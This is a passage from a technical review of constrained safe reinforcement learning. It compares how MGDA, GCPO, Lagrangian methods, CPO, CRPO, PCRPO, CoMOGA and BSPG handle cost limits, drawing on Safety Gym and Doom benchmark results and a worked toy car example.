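GCPO again met the limit on every task, and each Lagrangian method met it on three. GCPO also had the highest return on every task except Push 1, where TRPO-Lagrangian's return was about 50 percent higher.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this loss to the looser limit, which they say is easier for Lagrangian methods to satisfy and puts GCPO at a disadvantage because it tends to give up return to reduce cost. But the two methods had almost identical costs on Push 1, 44.71 and 44.72, so GCPO's final policy had a lower return without a meaningfully lower cost.

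TRPO-Lagrangian also had a higher return than GCPO on Push 1 when the limit was 25 (4.19 against 2.39). Zhou and colleagues count this as a win for GCPO because TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was 26.31, slightly over the limit. Their ranking rule matches one that Ray and colleagues proposed for comparing individual agents, but for comparing algorithms across many tasks, Ray and colleagues require only that the average violation be zero "or within noise of zero". The violation of 1.31 could well be noise, so crediting GCPO with a perfect record at the lower limit is a bit generous.

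Zhou and colleagues write that GCPO's cost and return both increase when the cost limit rises from 25 to 50, which they take as a sign that it adapts well. This is true on five tasks. On Push 2, however, cost rose from 20.92 to 43.03 while return fell from 2.98 to 2.52, so the policy GCPO found under the stricter limit would also have been the better one under the looser limit. The difference in return may be due to chance, but if it is real, GCPO also sometimes ends below the Pareto front.

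This experiment did not include MGDA. Since plain MGDA doesn't use the limit, its earlier results should still apply, apart from random variation. It would have met a limit of 50 on four tasks, compared with two under the earlier limit. On Goal 1, its return of 25.61 would have been the highest in the comparison, although the same policy exceeded the earlier limit by 61 percent.

Even so, MGDA's policy on Goal 1 was a poor trade-off. PPO-Lagrangian reached a return of 25.11 with a cost of 26.12. MGDA's return was half a unit higher, but its policy took 14 more unsafe steps per episode. Ray and colleagues had anticipated the underlying problem. Below a certain cost, further reductions usually don't make a system meaningfully safer, and they noted that multi-objective learning has no standard equivalent of a threshold marking this point.

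### How reliable the results are

Zhou and colleagues ran all seven methods themselves and had an interest in GCPO doing well. For the standard methods, Ray and colleagues had reported each method's return as a fraction of PPO's, averaged over the same six tasks. The same calculation on Zhou and colleagues' results gives very similar figures.

| Method | Ray and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
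|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| CPO | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.35 | 0.37 |

This close agreement makes it unlikely that Zhou and colleagues weakened these four baselines or set up the tasks incorrectly. It isn't evidence about MGDA, which Ray and colleagues didn't test. No outside figures exist to compare with MGDA's results, and a badly chosen step size could have produced some of the poor ones. Ray and colleagues also warn that they tuned their methods by hand and that other settings might do better.

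MGDA is also the only established Pareto method in the experiment, although Zhou and colleagues treat it as representative of the family. The most useful comparison to add would be MGDA with each gradient divided by its length, which would remove the effect of the units of cost. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the results whether Pareto methods have a general weakness or whether the problem comes from the particular scaling of reward and cost.

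Repeating the experiment exactly would be difficult. The conference proceedings version of the paper by Zhou and colleagues refers to appendices for GCPO's pseudo-code and the settings of all the methods, but doesn't include them. Co-author Feiyang Pan's web page lists the paper with a download marked "Coming soon" and no link to any code. A search found no public repository.

Later benchmarks routinely include some of the missing information. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, uses the same limit of 25 and the same 10 million training steps, and its tables include a spread with every average. In one of its tasks, with a simulated running robot, TRPO's return was 6,491 ± 2,507, a variation that a table of averages alone would not show.

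### Later uses of MGDA

Searches also found no independent test of plain MGDA under a cost limit. Later papers have used parts of the idea without repeating the experiment. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also deals with conflicts between reward and cost gradients, cites what appears to be this paper (Zhou and others, 2023), but only as a reference for PPO-Lagrangian.

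Xiang Ao and Qing He, two of the seven researchers behind GCPO, later worked with Li, Zhang and colleagues to apply a similar method to language models. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* combines MGDA with rescaled gradients to train models to be both helpful and harmless, and reports better trade-offs than earlier methods on two sets of human preference data. The task was to balance the two objectives and let users choose between them, with no cost limit, so the results don't show whether MGDA would violate one.

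The closest later work is *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026). Its method, COX-Q, uses a variant of MGDA to choose which actions the agent tries while collecting data. When the predicted cost is within the limit, the agent explores in the direction of higher predicted return. When it is over the limit, COX-Q looks for a change of action that doesn't lower the predicted return or raise the predicted cost. A Lagrangian method updates the policy itself. COX-Q was tested on several Safety Gym tasks, including Goal 2 and Push 1 with the Point robot. Because it uses the limit in both exploration and the policy update, we can't infer from its results which policies plain MGDA would settle on.

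## Whether other constrained methods fail in the same two ways

Methods that use the limit $d$ throughout training can fail in the same two ways as Pareto methods. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, they produced agents that barely moved and agents that went well over the limit. The causes differ from those of MGDA's failures, though, and in several cases a looser limit or a better training set-up got the agent moving again.

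### A hand that stops moving

The closest match to the parked car comes from CPO. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a simulated robot hand to turn a pen to a target orientation. The hand earns reward as the pen gets closer to the target, and incurs a cost of 1 if it drops the pen, which can happen only once per episode. A limit of 0.01 therefore allows one dropped pen per 100 episodes.

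As Mani and colleagues lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but became more cautious. At 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and settled on not moving. They call this a local optimum, but they don't show how much return a policy could earn under such a strict limit or state how many seeds the comparison used. They raised the limit to 0.1 for their main experiments.

Their explanation is *primacy bias*, the tendency of early experience to have a lasting effect on what an agent learns. Heavy penalties for early failures make the agent overestimate risk everywhere, so it stops exploring and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. A known remedy is to reset the agent during training. Mani and colleagues tried this with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and found significantly more failures without a significant gain in performance.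 This result doesn't support their explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because an agent that starts again may repeat its early mistakes.

The explanation also fits DQN better than CPO, because CPO doesn't subtract a penalty from the reward. When CPO estimates that the policy is over the limit, it takes a recovery step that lowers cost and ignores return. With a limit of 0.01, this would happen very often, because a single dropped pen in a batch of 50 episodes gives an estimated cost of 0.02.

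In a second experiment, an agent got stuck even without a cost limit. Mani and colleagues trained DQN to cross a small grid-world island, with a reward for reaching the goal and a large penalty for entering the water. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode ended, and its value estimates were low for every square. When its input also included the distance to the nearest water, it learned to reach the goal.

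They then built a version of this for harder tasks. A second network learns to predict how many steps away the next unsafe state is, and the agent receives the prediction as extra input. Over five seeds, this raised CPO's return on the pen task from 4,154 ± 1,798 to 7,176 ± 1,392 and cut dropped pens during training from 6,667 to 4,797. On Goal 1 from Safety Gym, with a limit of 10, CPO's return rose from 6.25 ± 3.28 to 11.63 ± 2.28. Since CPO's update rule stayed the same, some of its low return must have come from poor information about where the risks were.

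### Six methods in Doom

In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) compared more methods on a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark has six tasks built on the video game Doom, each with three difficulty levels, and the agent sees only the first-person screen image. They trained each method for 500 million steps with five seeds. The cost limit is 5 on three of the tasks and 50 on the other three.

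All six methods build on PPO:

- PPO itself ignores cost.
- PPO-Cost subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight.
- PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight through a multiplier.
- PPO-PID also adjusts a multiplier, but with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that responds to the size of an error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.
- P3O uses a penalty that, according to Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, rises steadily to a fixed maximum.
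- PPO-Sauté adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's input.

The table gives return, then cost, for four of the 18 settings. The figures come from *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026), which lists them alongside results for its own method.

| Task and level | Limit | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | P3O | PPO-Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
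| Precipice Plunge 1 (climb down a cave without falling) | 50 | 147.24 / 44.96 | 231.53 / 43.91 | 242.53 / 176.41 | 237.72 / 0.69 |
| Remedy Rush 2 (collect health items, avoid poison) | 5 | 28.75 / 5.72 | 32.92 / 5.15 | 31.91 / 4.85 | 0.01 / 0.03 |
| Remedy Rush 3 | 5 | 8.02 / 9.74 | 13.51 / 5.14 | 14.29 / 4.19 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Detonator's Dilemma 3 (blow up barrels, spare bystanders) | 5 | 19.27 / 5.26 | 20.49 / 4.87 | 26.73 / 7.49 | 49.95 / 19.79 |

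Tomilin and colleagues conclude that PPO-Lagrangian stays close to the limit but often earns the lowest return. Its average cost exceeded the limit in 15 of the 18 settings, by less than 15 percent in all but one of those. It had the lowest return of the six methods in five settings, and a lower return than both PPO-PID and P3O in every setting.

Safety doesn't always require this low return. On Precipice Plunge 1, PPO-Cost earned 61 percent more than PPO-Lagrangian with almost no fall damage. Unlike the parked car, PPO-Lagrangian's policy there used most of its cost allowance, but it gained very little from doing so.

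Tomilin and colleagues judged PPO-PID the best method overall. They write that it consistently meets the constraints, which is slightly generous, since its average cost exceeded the limit in nine of the 18 settings, though never by more than 5 percent. PPO-PID earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in all 18.

P3O exceeded the cost limit in eight settings, most severely on Precipice Plunge, where its cost reached 429 at the hardest level. This may be because its penalty has a fixed maximum. If taking fall damage is still worthwhile at that maximum, P3O cannot penalise it any further.

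PPO-Cost made both errors named in the claim by Zhou and colleagues. On levels 2 and 3 of Remedy Rush, it collected almost nothing and touched almost no poison, although PPO-PID earned 32.92 and 13.51 there. On Detonator's Dilemma 3, it had the highest return of any method and nearly four times the permitted cost. PPO-Cost doesn't require return and cost to improve together, but like MGDA it leaves the cost limit out of its update. The same weight on cost can be too heavy for one task and too light for another, and nothing in the update detects this.

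Excessive caution can also be temporary. Tomilin and colleagues mapped where PPO-PID's agent went during training on Remedy Rush 1. It first explored at random, then collected items greedily at a high cost, then restricted its movements until the cost was under the limit. Finally, it gradually collected more items again while keeping the cost low. An agent in the restricted phase may have to accept some extra cost to earn more, which MGDA never does.

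### How a multiplier goes wrong

Kushwaha and colleagues give the usual update of the Lagrangian multiplier as

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\lambda$ never goes below zero. The multiplier takes time to adjust, and what matters is how far the policy moves in the meantime.

The two-parameter car from the worked example shows this. Its return peaks at speed 4, but its best feasible speed is 1 under a cost limit of 0.5. Suppose the car starts parked with $\lambda=0$. Its cost is below the limit, so the multiplier stays at zero and the car accelerates. If $\alpha$ is very small, the car gets close to speed 4, where the cost is sixteen times the limit, before the multiplier has grown enough to slow it down. If $\alpha$ is more than four times the step size for the policy, the car's speed swings above and below 1 before it settles.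 In both cases the car ends at the right speed, but a training run that stops too early would produce a policy that drives too fast or too slowly.

Yu and colleagues measured the overshoot on two simulated running robots, Ant and Walker2d, with a limit of 25 on the cost of going too fast. Over five seeds, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit at 38.7 percent of the logged updates on Ant and 41.7 percent on Walker2d. Its average costs in the final results were 22.46 and 13.49, both within the limit, so a table of final results would not show most of the violations.

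Their own method, PPO-SDLA, reduced these percentages to 6.7 and 13.0. It computes the multiplier afresh from each batch of episodes and can start to penalise cost before the average reaches the limit. On both robots, its multiplier changed at least ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's did (0.0865 against 0.0075 on Ant). This suggests that PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier adjusted too slowly in these runs.

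Yu and colleagues show mathematically that abrupt switching is a separate problem. For a fixed policy with cost $C$ and cost limit $d$, the exact Lagrangian multiplier is the value of $\lambda$ between zero and some maximum that minimises $\lambda(d-C)$. This expression is linear in $\lambda$, so its minimum is at one end of the range. With a limit of 25 and a maximum of 10, a cost of 24.9 gives $\lambda=0$ and a cost of 25.1 gives $\lambda=10$. PPO-Lagrangian avoids this jump by taking small steps, but small steps cause the delay. Increasing $\alpha$ reduces the delay but brings the method closer to abrupt switching.

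When the limit $d$ is zero, $C-d$ can't be negative because cost can't be. Wagner and colleagues point out that the multiplier can then only increase. If early violations push it too high, it can't come down again once the agent has learned to behave safely. They add that the results become very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value, since a small one can permit unsafe behaviour and a large one can make the agent permanently too cautious.

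Wagner and colleagues tested this regime on robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five seeds and 20 million steps per run. On level 2 of the Goal task with the Point robot, both Lagrangian methods stayed well above the cost limit of zero. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 2.8 ± 2.2 and a cost of 42 ± 18. TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 17 ± 9 and also earned almost no return (0.11 ± 0.35). Wagner and colleagues' own method, SB-TRPO, had about the same cost as TRPO-Lagrangian, 18 ± 6, but a return of 2.4 ± 0.6.

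### CPO and its recovery steps

With a cost limit of zero, CPO tends to fail by being too cautious. In the Car Circle task, a car earns reward for driving round a circle, with the most reward along the outer edge, and incurs a cost for leaving the permitted area. CPO's average return was 0.96 ± 0.75, compared with 7.5 ± 1.5 for SB-TRPO, although both had an average cost below 1. In the videos, CPO's car moves back and forth near the centre of the circle. In a swimming task, CPO's robot sometimes stays in place or swims backwards.

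To find out why, Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each policy update and the reward gradient on Car Circle and on a button-pressing task. For CPO and a related method, C-TRPO, the angles were mostly around 90 degrees or above, so few of their updates did much to raise return. For SB-TRPO on Car Circle, they were mostly between 60 and 70 degrees. SB-TRPO requires only a fixed fraction of the largest possible fall in cost (75 percent in these tests) and uses the remaining freedom to raise return.

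Wagner and colleagues infer that CPO spends much of its training on recovery steps. They don't report how many steps these are, but the inference is reasonable. In a network with thousands of parameters, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so we would expect an angle of 90 degrees from updates computed without regard to reward.

Wagner and colleagues also give a small problem in which recovery steps do lasting harm. The agent first chooses whether to enter a rewarding state and, if it enters, then chooses between a safe action and a costly one. The best policy enters and takes the safe action. They prove that when the cost limit is zero, CPO never increases the probability of entering, because entering less often is one way to reduce cost. An agent that starts with a 0.5 probability of entering can therefore earn at most half of the best return.

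A simplified version allows a comparison with MGDA. The parameters are $p$, the probability of entering, and $q$, the probability of the costly action, and both start at 0.5. Without discounting, the return is $p$ and the cost is $pq$.

- **Recovery steps only.** Following the cost gradient lowers $p$ and $q$ at the same rate, and both approach zero. The agent ends up never entering, with no return.
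- **MGDA.** Return rises by exactly as much as cost falls. The cost starts at 0.25, so the agent ends at $p=0.75$ and $q=0$, with a return of 0.75.
- **CPO with a limit of 0.04.** Recovery lowers both probabilities to 0.2, where the cost meets the limit. CPO then raises $p$ to 1 while lowering $q$ to 0.04, and reaches the best possible return of 1.

Requiring return and cost to improve together can help, because it keeps MGDA from giving up return to reduce cost when a better way to reduce cost exists. But MGDA ends with a return of 0.75 whatever the cost limit is, while a small positive limit is enough to stop CPO from getting stuck.

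Experiments with a looser limit also support this. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15 on Car Circle, CPO's return from episodes without any violation rose from 0.96 to 8.3, but the share of such episodes fell from 99 to 54 percent. A zero limit doesn't always keep CPO's return low, though. On a task where a hopping robot must stay under a speed limit, CPO had no violations, and its return of 880 ± 185 was about the same as SB-TRPO's 860 ± 377.

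### Where each method can stop

The failures above happen during training, but whether a method can leave a bad policy depends on its *fixed points*, the policies at which its update is zero. A Lagrangian method updates both the policy and the multiplier, so both must stop changing. The policy stops when $g_R+\lambda g_C=0$. The multiplier stops when the cost equals $d$, or when $\lambda$ is zero and the cost is below $d$. Together these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, and MGDA's stopping rule covers only the condition on the policy.

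For the two-parameter car with a limit of 0.5, the only Lagrangian fixed point is at speed 1, with $\lambda=3$. Raising the limit to 2 moves the fixed point to speed 2, with $\lambda=1$. MGDA can stop at any speed from 0 to 4 under either limit.

The table extends the comparison to other methods, assuming exact gradients.

| Method | Can stop below the limit when | Can stop above the limit when |
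|---|---|---|
| MGDA | gradients are opposed, or either is zero | gradients are opposed, or either is zero |
| Fixed penalty | the weighted sum has zero gradient | the weighted sum has zero gradient |
| Lagrangian | $\lambda=0$ and $g_R=0$ | the multiplier has reached a maximum |
| CPO | no permitted step raises return | $g_C=0$, so no small step lowers cost |

Under a positive limit, neither the parked car nor the racer is a fixed point of the Lagrangian method. The parked car's cost is below the limit, so the multiplier falls to zero and the car follows $g_R$ and drives off. For the racer, the multiplier keeps rising until the racer slows down, unless the multiplier reaches a set maximum. A Lagrangian agent can freeze permanently under a positive limit only if its return gradient is zero or appears to be zero in the batches it collects. This can easily happen when the agent has never discovered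 what earns reward.

### Shared causes

Poor exploration affects every method in these experiments, including those with the right fixed points. Tomilin and colleagues tested this by training PPO-PID for 100 million steps on each of the three levels in turn, and comparing it with an agent trained for all 300 million steps on level 3. On Remedy Rush, the agent that started with easier levels earned 18.82 and the other earned 6.65, and both stayed within the limit. On Collateral Damage, a shooting task, the agent that started with easier levels earned 15.32 and the other earned 11.46, with almost no difference in cost. Both agents had the same update rule and the same amount of training, so the update rule can't explain the difference in return.

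Even an agent that ignores cost can get stuck in a local optimum. On level 1 of Armament Burden, the agent carries weapons to a delivery zone and slows down if it is overloaded. Plain PPO, which maximises only return, achieved a return of 9.68 with a cost of 109. This was about half the return of PPO-SDLA, which achieved 19.46 with a cost of 12.80, and of human players, who achieved 18.60.

Sparse costs make it hard to learn what is dangerous. In the Goal and Push tasks, a robot that narrowly misses a hazard gets the same cost as one that stays far away. Wagner and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, which they attribute partly to sparse costs and noisy gradient estimates. MGDA would face these problems too, and it has the added difficulty of taking a zero step when a batch contains no cost.

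Apart from these shared causes, two features of MGDA remain. Its update doesn't use the limit $d$, and PPO-Cost shows that this alone can produce both errors. MGDA also requires each update to improve all objectives together, and adding $d$ to the update wouldn't help much while that requirement remained.

None of these newer studies included MGDA, so they can't show how much of its poor results in Safety Gym came from the shared causes. The best available evidence is still the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which three other constrained methods were tested with the same sparse costs on Push 2 and all beat MGDA on both measures.

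## Methods that bring the cost limit into the update

A method can leave a racing policy whose gradients are opposed only if it detects that the cost is over the limit and lets the return fall. MGDA does neither, but several other methods do one or both. A simple way to compare them is to start each one at a Pareto-stationary policy that breaks the limit.

The two-parameter car from the worked example has such a policy when it drives at speed 3.5 without weaving. Its cost is half the square of its speed, which is 6.125 here. The limit is 0.5, so the best feasible speed is 1.

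### Switching between return and cost

CRPO, which Tengyu Xu, Yingbin Liang and Guanghui Lan proposed in 2021, never combines the two gradients. At each update it compares the estimated cost with the limit plus a small tolerance $\tau$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\, g_R\ \text{ if } C\le d+\tau,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\, g_C\ \text{ if } C> d+\tau .$$

The second case is the recovery step that Zhou and colleagues rejected as inefficient. It starts slowing the car at once. With a step size of 0.1 and no tolerance, twelve cost steps bring the speed from 3.5 down to 0.99. The next step is a return step, which raises the speed to 1.29 and puts the cost over the limit again. From then on the speed alternates between about 0.9 and 1.3, with two or three cost steps for each return step.

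Smaller steps narrow this swing, and the ratio of cost steps to return steps approaches three, which is also the value of the Lagrange multiplier at the best feasible policy. CRPO therefore weighs cost against return much as a Lagrangian method does, but the weight comes from how often it takes each kind of step, so there is no multiplier to tune.

CRPO can still stop above the limit if the cost gradient is zero. This happens, for example, if a racer crashes on every run and small changes to its driving leave its cost just as high. None of the methods below can lower the cost of such a policy either, because they all rely on a gradient.

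In the appendix of their CoMOGA paper, Kim and colleagues prove a general result that covers this kind of switching. It assumes finitely many states and actions, a softmax policy with one parameter per state-action pair, exact gradients, and natural gradient steps, which measure distance by how much the action probabilities change. Over the updates at which the cost is within the tolerance, the average shortfall in return and the average violation are each at most a constant divided by $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the total number of updates.

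With 100 state-action pairs, rewards and costs between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the constant in the bound is about $1.6\times10^8$. The bound therefore falls below one unit of cost only after more than $10^{16}$ updates. The result shows that switching works in principle, but it gives no useful estimate of how long a real training run would take.

The guarantee also applies only to averages, and a switching method with a fixed step size can't offer a stronger one. The car's policy keeps cycling, so whoever stops the training has to pick a policy from the cycle that is within the limit.

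### A band around the limit

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduces PCRPO, which is meant to reduce this back-and-forth. It argues that a step for return near the limit can undo part of the preceding step for cost, and that switching wastes samples when the gradients conflict. PCRPO puts a band around the limit, from $d-h$ to $d+h$ (the two sides may have different widths), and has three kinds of update:

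- Above the band, it follows $g_C$ alone.
- Below the band, it follows $g_R$ alone.
- Inside the band, it combines the two gradients.

If the gradients don't conflict, the combination is their plain average. If they do, PCRPO first removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other,

$$g_R^+=g_R-\frac{g_R\cdot g_C}{\|g_C\|^2}\,g_C,\qquad g_C^+=g_C-\frac{g_R\cdot g_C}{\|g_R\|^2}\,g_R,$$

and then averages the results.

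If the gradients are exactly opposed, then $g_R=-k\,g_C$ for some positive $k$. The fraction in the first formula is then $-k$, so $g_R^+=-k\,g_C+k\,g_C=0$. The same calculation gives $g_C^+=0$. Inside the band, PCRPO therefore takes no step at such a policy, and neither would MGDA.

It also slows down well before that point. If the angle between the gradients is $\varphi$, projection shortens each one by a factor of $\sin\varphi$, and the gains per unit of step size are

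$$\tfrac12\|g_R\|^2\sin^2\varphi\ \text{ in return},\qquad \tfrac12\|g_C\|^2\sin^2\varphi\ \text{ in cost}.$$

When the gradients are 175 degrees apart, both gains are less than 1 percent of what gradients of the same length would give at 90 degrees. This kind of stall can therefore happen with noisy gradients, even though they are rarely exactly opposed.

The two gains are in the ratio of the squared lengths, as they are under gradient rebalancing. Both steps are combinations of the same two gradients and produce gains in the same ratio, so they must point in the same direction. For the pair used earlier, $g_R=(1,0)$ and $g_C=(-2,4)$, PCRPO's step is $(0.4,\,2.2)$, which is 12.5 times the rebalanced step of $(0.032,\,0.176)$. So when gradients conflict inside the band, PCRPO moves in the same direction as GCPO would without its weight clipping, and it doesn't use the limit there either.

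### Why the band has to shrink

For the car, we use a band from 0.25 to 0.75 around the limit of 0.5 and assume small steps. The table shows where three starting points lead.

| Start | What happens | Final speed | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 3.5, no weaving | Slows to the upper edge, then stalls | 1.22 | 4.15 | 0.75 |
| Parked | Accelerates to the lower edge, then stalls | 0.71 | 2.58 | 0.25 |
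| Speed 0.5, weaving 3 | Enters the band and stops weaving there | 0.93 | 3.30 | 0.44 |

In the last run, the gradients are not opposed when the policy enters the band, so PCRPO can improve return and cost together until the car stops weaving. The band is useful in this situation. In the other two runs, return and cost can no longer be improved together, and the policy stops at whichever edge of the band it reaches first. One of these policies exceeds the cost limit by 50 percent, and the other has a return about a quarter below the best feasible return of 3.5.

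Shrinking the band fixes both problems. PCRPO resumes its cost steps when the upper edge drops below the policy's current cost, and resumes its return steps when the lower edge rises above it. These steps move the policy's cost to the limit as the band narrows, and PCRPO turns back into CRPO as the width approaches zero.

An experiment with a simulated walking robot fits this account. With a fixed band of 20 on either side of the limit, the cost settled at the edge of the band. When the band shrank during training, the cost settled at the limit and return remained good. But the printed rule for shrinking the band replaces $h$ with $h-h/T$ at each iteration. If $T$ is the number of iterations, a band that starts at 20 is still about 7.4 wide on each side at the end of training. Subtracting a fixed share of the original width at each iteration would reduce it to zero.

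The same experiment included a setting with an infinite upper edge. PCRPO then never takes a pure cost step, and a policy whose reward and cost gradients oppose each other can stay over the limit forever, as it can with MGDA. The paper fairly describes this setting as mainly optimising reward while "slightly ensuring safety".

### What the evidence for PCRPO covers

The convergence theorems for PCRPO don't rule out these stalls or establish the paper's conclusion that PCRPO improves steadily and converges to optimal performance. They apply to angles from 0 up to but not including 180 degrees, and they bound the change in a single function, the return minus the cost, whose gradient is $g_R+g_C$. An increase at every step does not imply that this function reaches its maximum, and the maximum need not be feasible. For the car, the maximum is at speed 2, where the cost is four times the limit.

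PCRPO's results come as learning curves. It had a higher return and a better cost than CRPO on two tasks where a simulated robot walks or stands up. Cost in the walking task is a weighted sum of squared motor commands, so "safety" there means saving energy. On two speed-limited running tasks from the OmniSafe library, with 10 million training steps, PCRPO stayed within the limit, unlike PPO-Lagrangian. Its return was higher than PPO-Lagrangian's on one of these tasks and comparable on the other.

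The paper reports that PCRPO outperformed a version based on PCGrad, which it describes as projecting only one of the two gradients. In Kim and colleagues' formula, however, PCGrad projects both gradients and adds the results, giving twice the step that PCRPO takes inside the band. The experiment therefore shows an advantage over projecting one gradient, not over PCGrad.

### The limit as a condition on the step

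CoMOGA, by Kim and colleagues, takes a different approach and writes the limit into the problem that determines each step. It handles several rewards at once, such as speed and energy efficiency, with gradients $g_i$ and weights $\omega_i$ that express the user's preference. While the policy is feasible, CoMOGA looks for the smallest parameter change $v$ that satisfies

$$g_i\cdot v\;\ge\;\omega_i\,\epsilon\,\|g_i\|\ \text{ for every reward } i,\qquad C-g_C\cdot v\;\le\;d,$$

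and shortens it if it is longer than $\epsilon$. The left-hand conditions require progress on every reward. The right-hand condition only requires the predicted cost to stay within the limit, so cost is free to rise as long as there is room.

Unlike MGDA, CoMOGA doesn't require the cost to fall, so with one reward the parked car drives off. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, its speed stops increasing somewhere between 0.95 and 1, when another full step would exceed the limit. A smaller $\epsilon$ brings the final speed closer to 1.

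If the policy is over the limit, CoMOGA drops the conditions on reward and takes a recovery step, the smallest change that brings the predicted cost back to $d$:

$$v=\frac{C-d}{\|g_C\|^2}\,g_C .$$

It again shortens the step to $\epsilon$ if necessary. From speed 3.5, this slows the car by 0.05 per update and brings it to the limit after about 50 updates. Opposed gradients don't prevent this, because the step doesn't use $g_R$.

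Even when a policy is within the cost limit, CoMOGA still requires all the rewards to improve together. If two rewards have opposed gradients, no $v$ meets both conditions and CoMOGA takes no step, even if the policy's cost is far below the limit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the policies CoMOGA finds for different preferences may cover only a narrow part of the Pareto front because it never lets a reward decrease.

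A slightly modified CoMOGA provably converges to a policy that is Pareto-optimal among the feasible ones. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, natural gradients, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and at least one policy that meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). It also requires the weights on the reward gradients to sum to one at every feasible step. But when the conditions on the update have no solution, the algorithm sets all the weights to zero, so the theorem doesn't seem to cover the case where CoMOGA stalls.

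### Walking robots with three limits

The main experiments use simulated robots with two or four legs, which must follow randomly chosen velocity commands while using little energy. Three cost limits apply to the robot's balance, the height of its centre of mass and the timing of its footsteps. Kim and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and scored it by hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of outcomes its feasible policies dominate.

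CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume on both robots and met all three limits. Its lead was clearest on the two-legged robot, which falls over easily. On the four-legged robot, an existing constrained method called LP3 did about as well. The results are given as curves rather than tables, and the shaded bands understate the variation between seeds because they show only a quarter of the standard deviation.

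The ablations are more useful here than the ranking, because they separate conflict avoidance from the handling of the limits.

| Version | How it combines rewards | How it handles limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMOGA | Every reward must improve | Condition on the step, recovery step | Limits met, highest hypervolume |
| Weighted sum | Fixed weights | Condition on the step, recovery step | Limits met, lower hypervolume |
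| Lagrangian | Every reward must improve | Learned multipliers | Unstable handling of the limits |

The robots remained safe when a weighted sum replaced the conflict-avoiding step, but their safety became unreliable when the treatment of the limits was replaced. In an earlier version of the paper, Kim and colleagues also combined CAGrad with a Lagrangian, and the four-legged robot then broke the second of its three limits. Avoiding conflict helped these robots earn more reward, but the part of the update that contained $d$ kept them within their limits.

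CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume on each of the four Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks tested and met every limit, although its lead over CAGrad was small on one task. The extra computation is modest. Solving for the step took about 0.014 seconds of a roughly 10-second update, and operations involving second derivatives, which the natural gradient needs, took 13 to 18 percent of the time.

### Steering towards the limit from both sides

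A recovery step corrects the policy only when its cost is over the limit. The method in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also corrects policies whose cost is too far below it. The paper starts from a theorem about finite problems: if no policy with the highest possible return is feasible, then every best feasible policy has a cost of exactly $d$.

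To prove this, suppose a best feasible policy had a cost below $d$. We can mix its state-action visit frequencies with a small share of those from a policy that has the highest return regardless of cost. Return and cost are linear in these frequencies, so the mixture has a higher return and, if the share is small enough, its cost is still at most $d$. This contradicts the assumption that the original policy was the best feasible one.

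Their method, BSPG, therefore adds two steps with different purposes:

$$\underbrace{g_R-\frac{g_R\cdot g_C}{\|g_C\|^2}\,g_C}_{\text{raises return at constant cost}}\;+\;\underbrace{\eta\,(C-d)\,\frac{g_C}{\|g_C\|}}_{\text{moves cost towards } d}.$$

The left-hand part is the return gradient with its component along $g_C$ removed, so it leaves cost unchanged to first order. The right-hand part lowers cost when the policy is over the limit and raises it when the policy is under, and this effect grows with the distance from the limit.

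At speed 3.5, the gradients are opposed and the left-hand part is zero. The right-hand part is $-5.625\,\eta$, so the car slows down. At speed 0.5, the right-hand part is $+0.375\,\eta$, so the car accelerates. In both cases the car settles at speed 1. MGDA could not have accelerated the car from 0.5 because doing so raises the cost, even though using each unit of spare allowance initially adds seven units of return.

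A BSPG step is also a step on the Lagrangian, with the multiplier recomputed each time. For the car, the multiplier at the cost limit is 3, which is the correct value. The multiplier doesn't have to build up over many updates, so BSPG avoids the lag that makes ordinary Lagrangian methods overshoot.

### Where boundary-seeking goes wrong

Fan and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and shrinking step sizes, the cost converges to $d$ from either side. Their proof assumes that the length of the cost gradient stays above some positive number throughout training. This assumption excludes the flat, zero-cost regions in which MGDA gets stuck. The practical version of BSPG adds a small constant to its denominators. At a policy with $g_C=0$, it therefore follows the return gradient, which would get the parked car moving, although the convergence proof doesn't apply there.

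If training converges, the final policy has a cost of $d$ and its gradients lie along the same line, though not necessarily in opposite directions. Suppose the car's designer sets a generous cost limit of 10. Speed 4 has the highest return of any policy, 8, and a cost of only 8. BSPG still pushes the car to speed 4.47, where the cost reaches 10 and the return falls to 7.89. Slowing down would improve both return and cost, so this policy isn't Pareto-stationary, and MGDA would have moved away from it.

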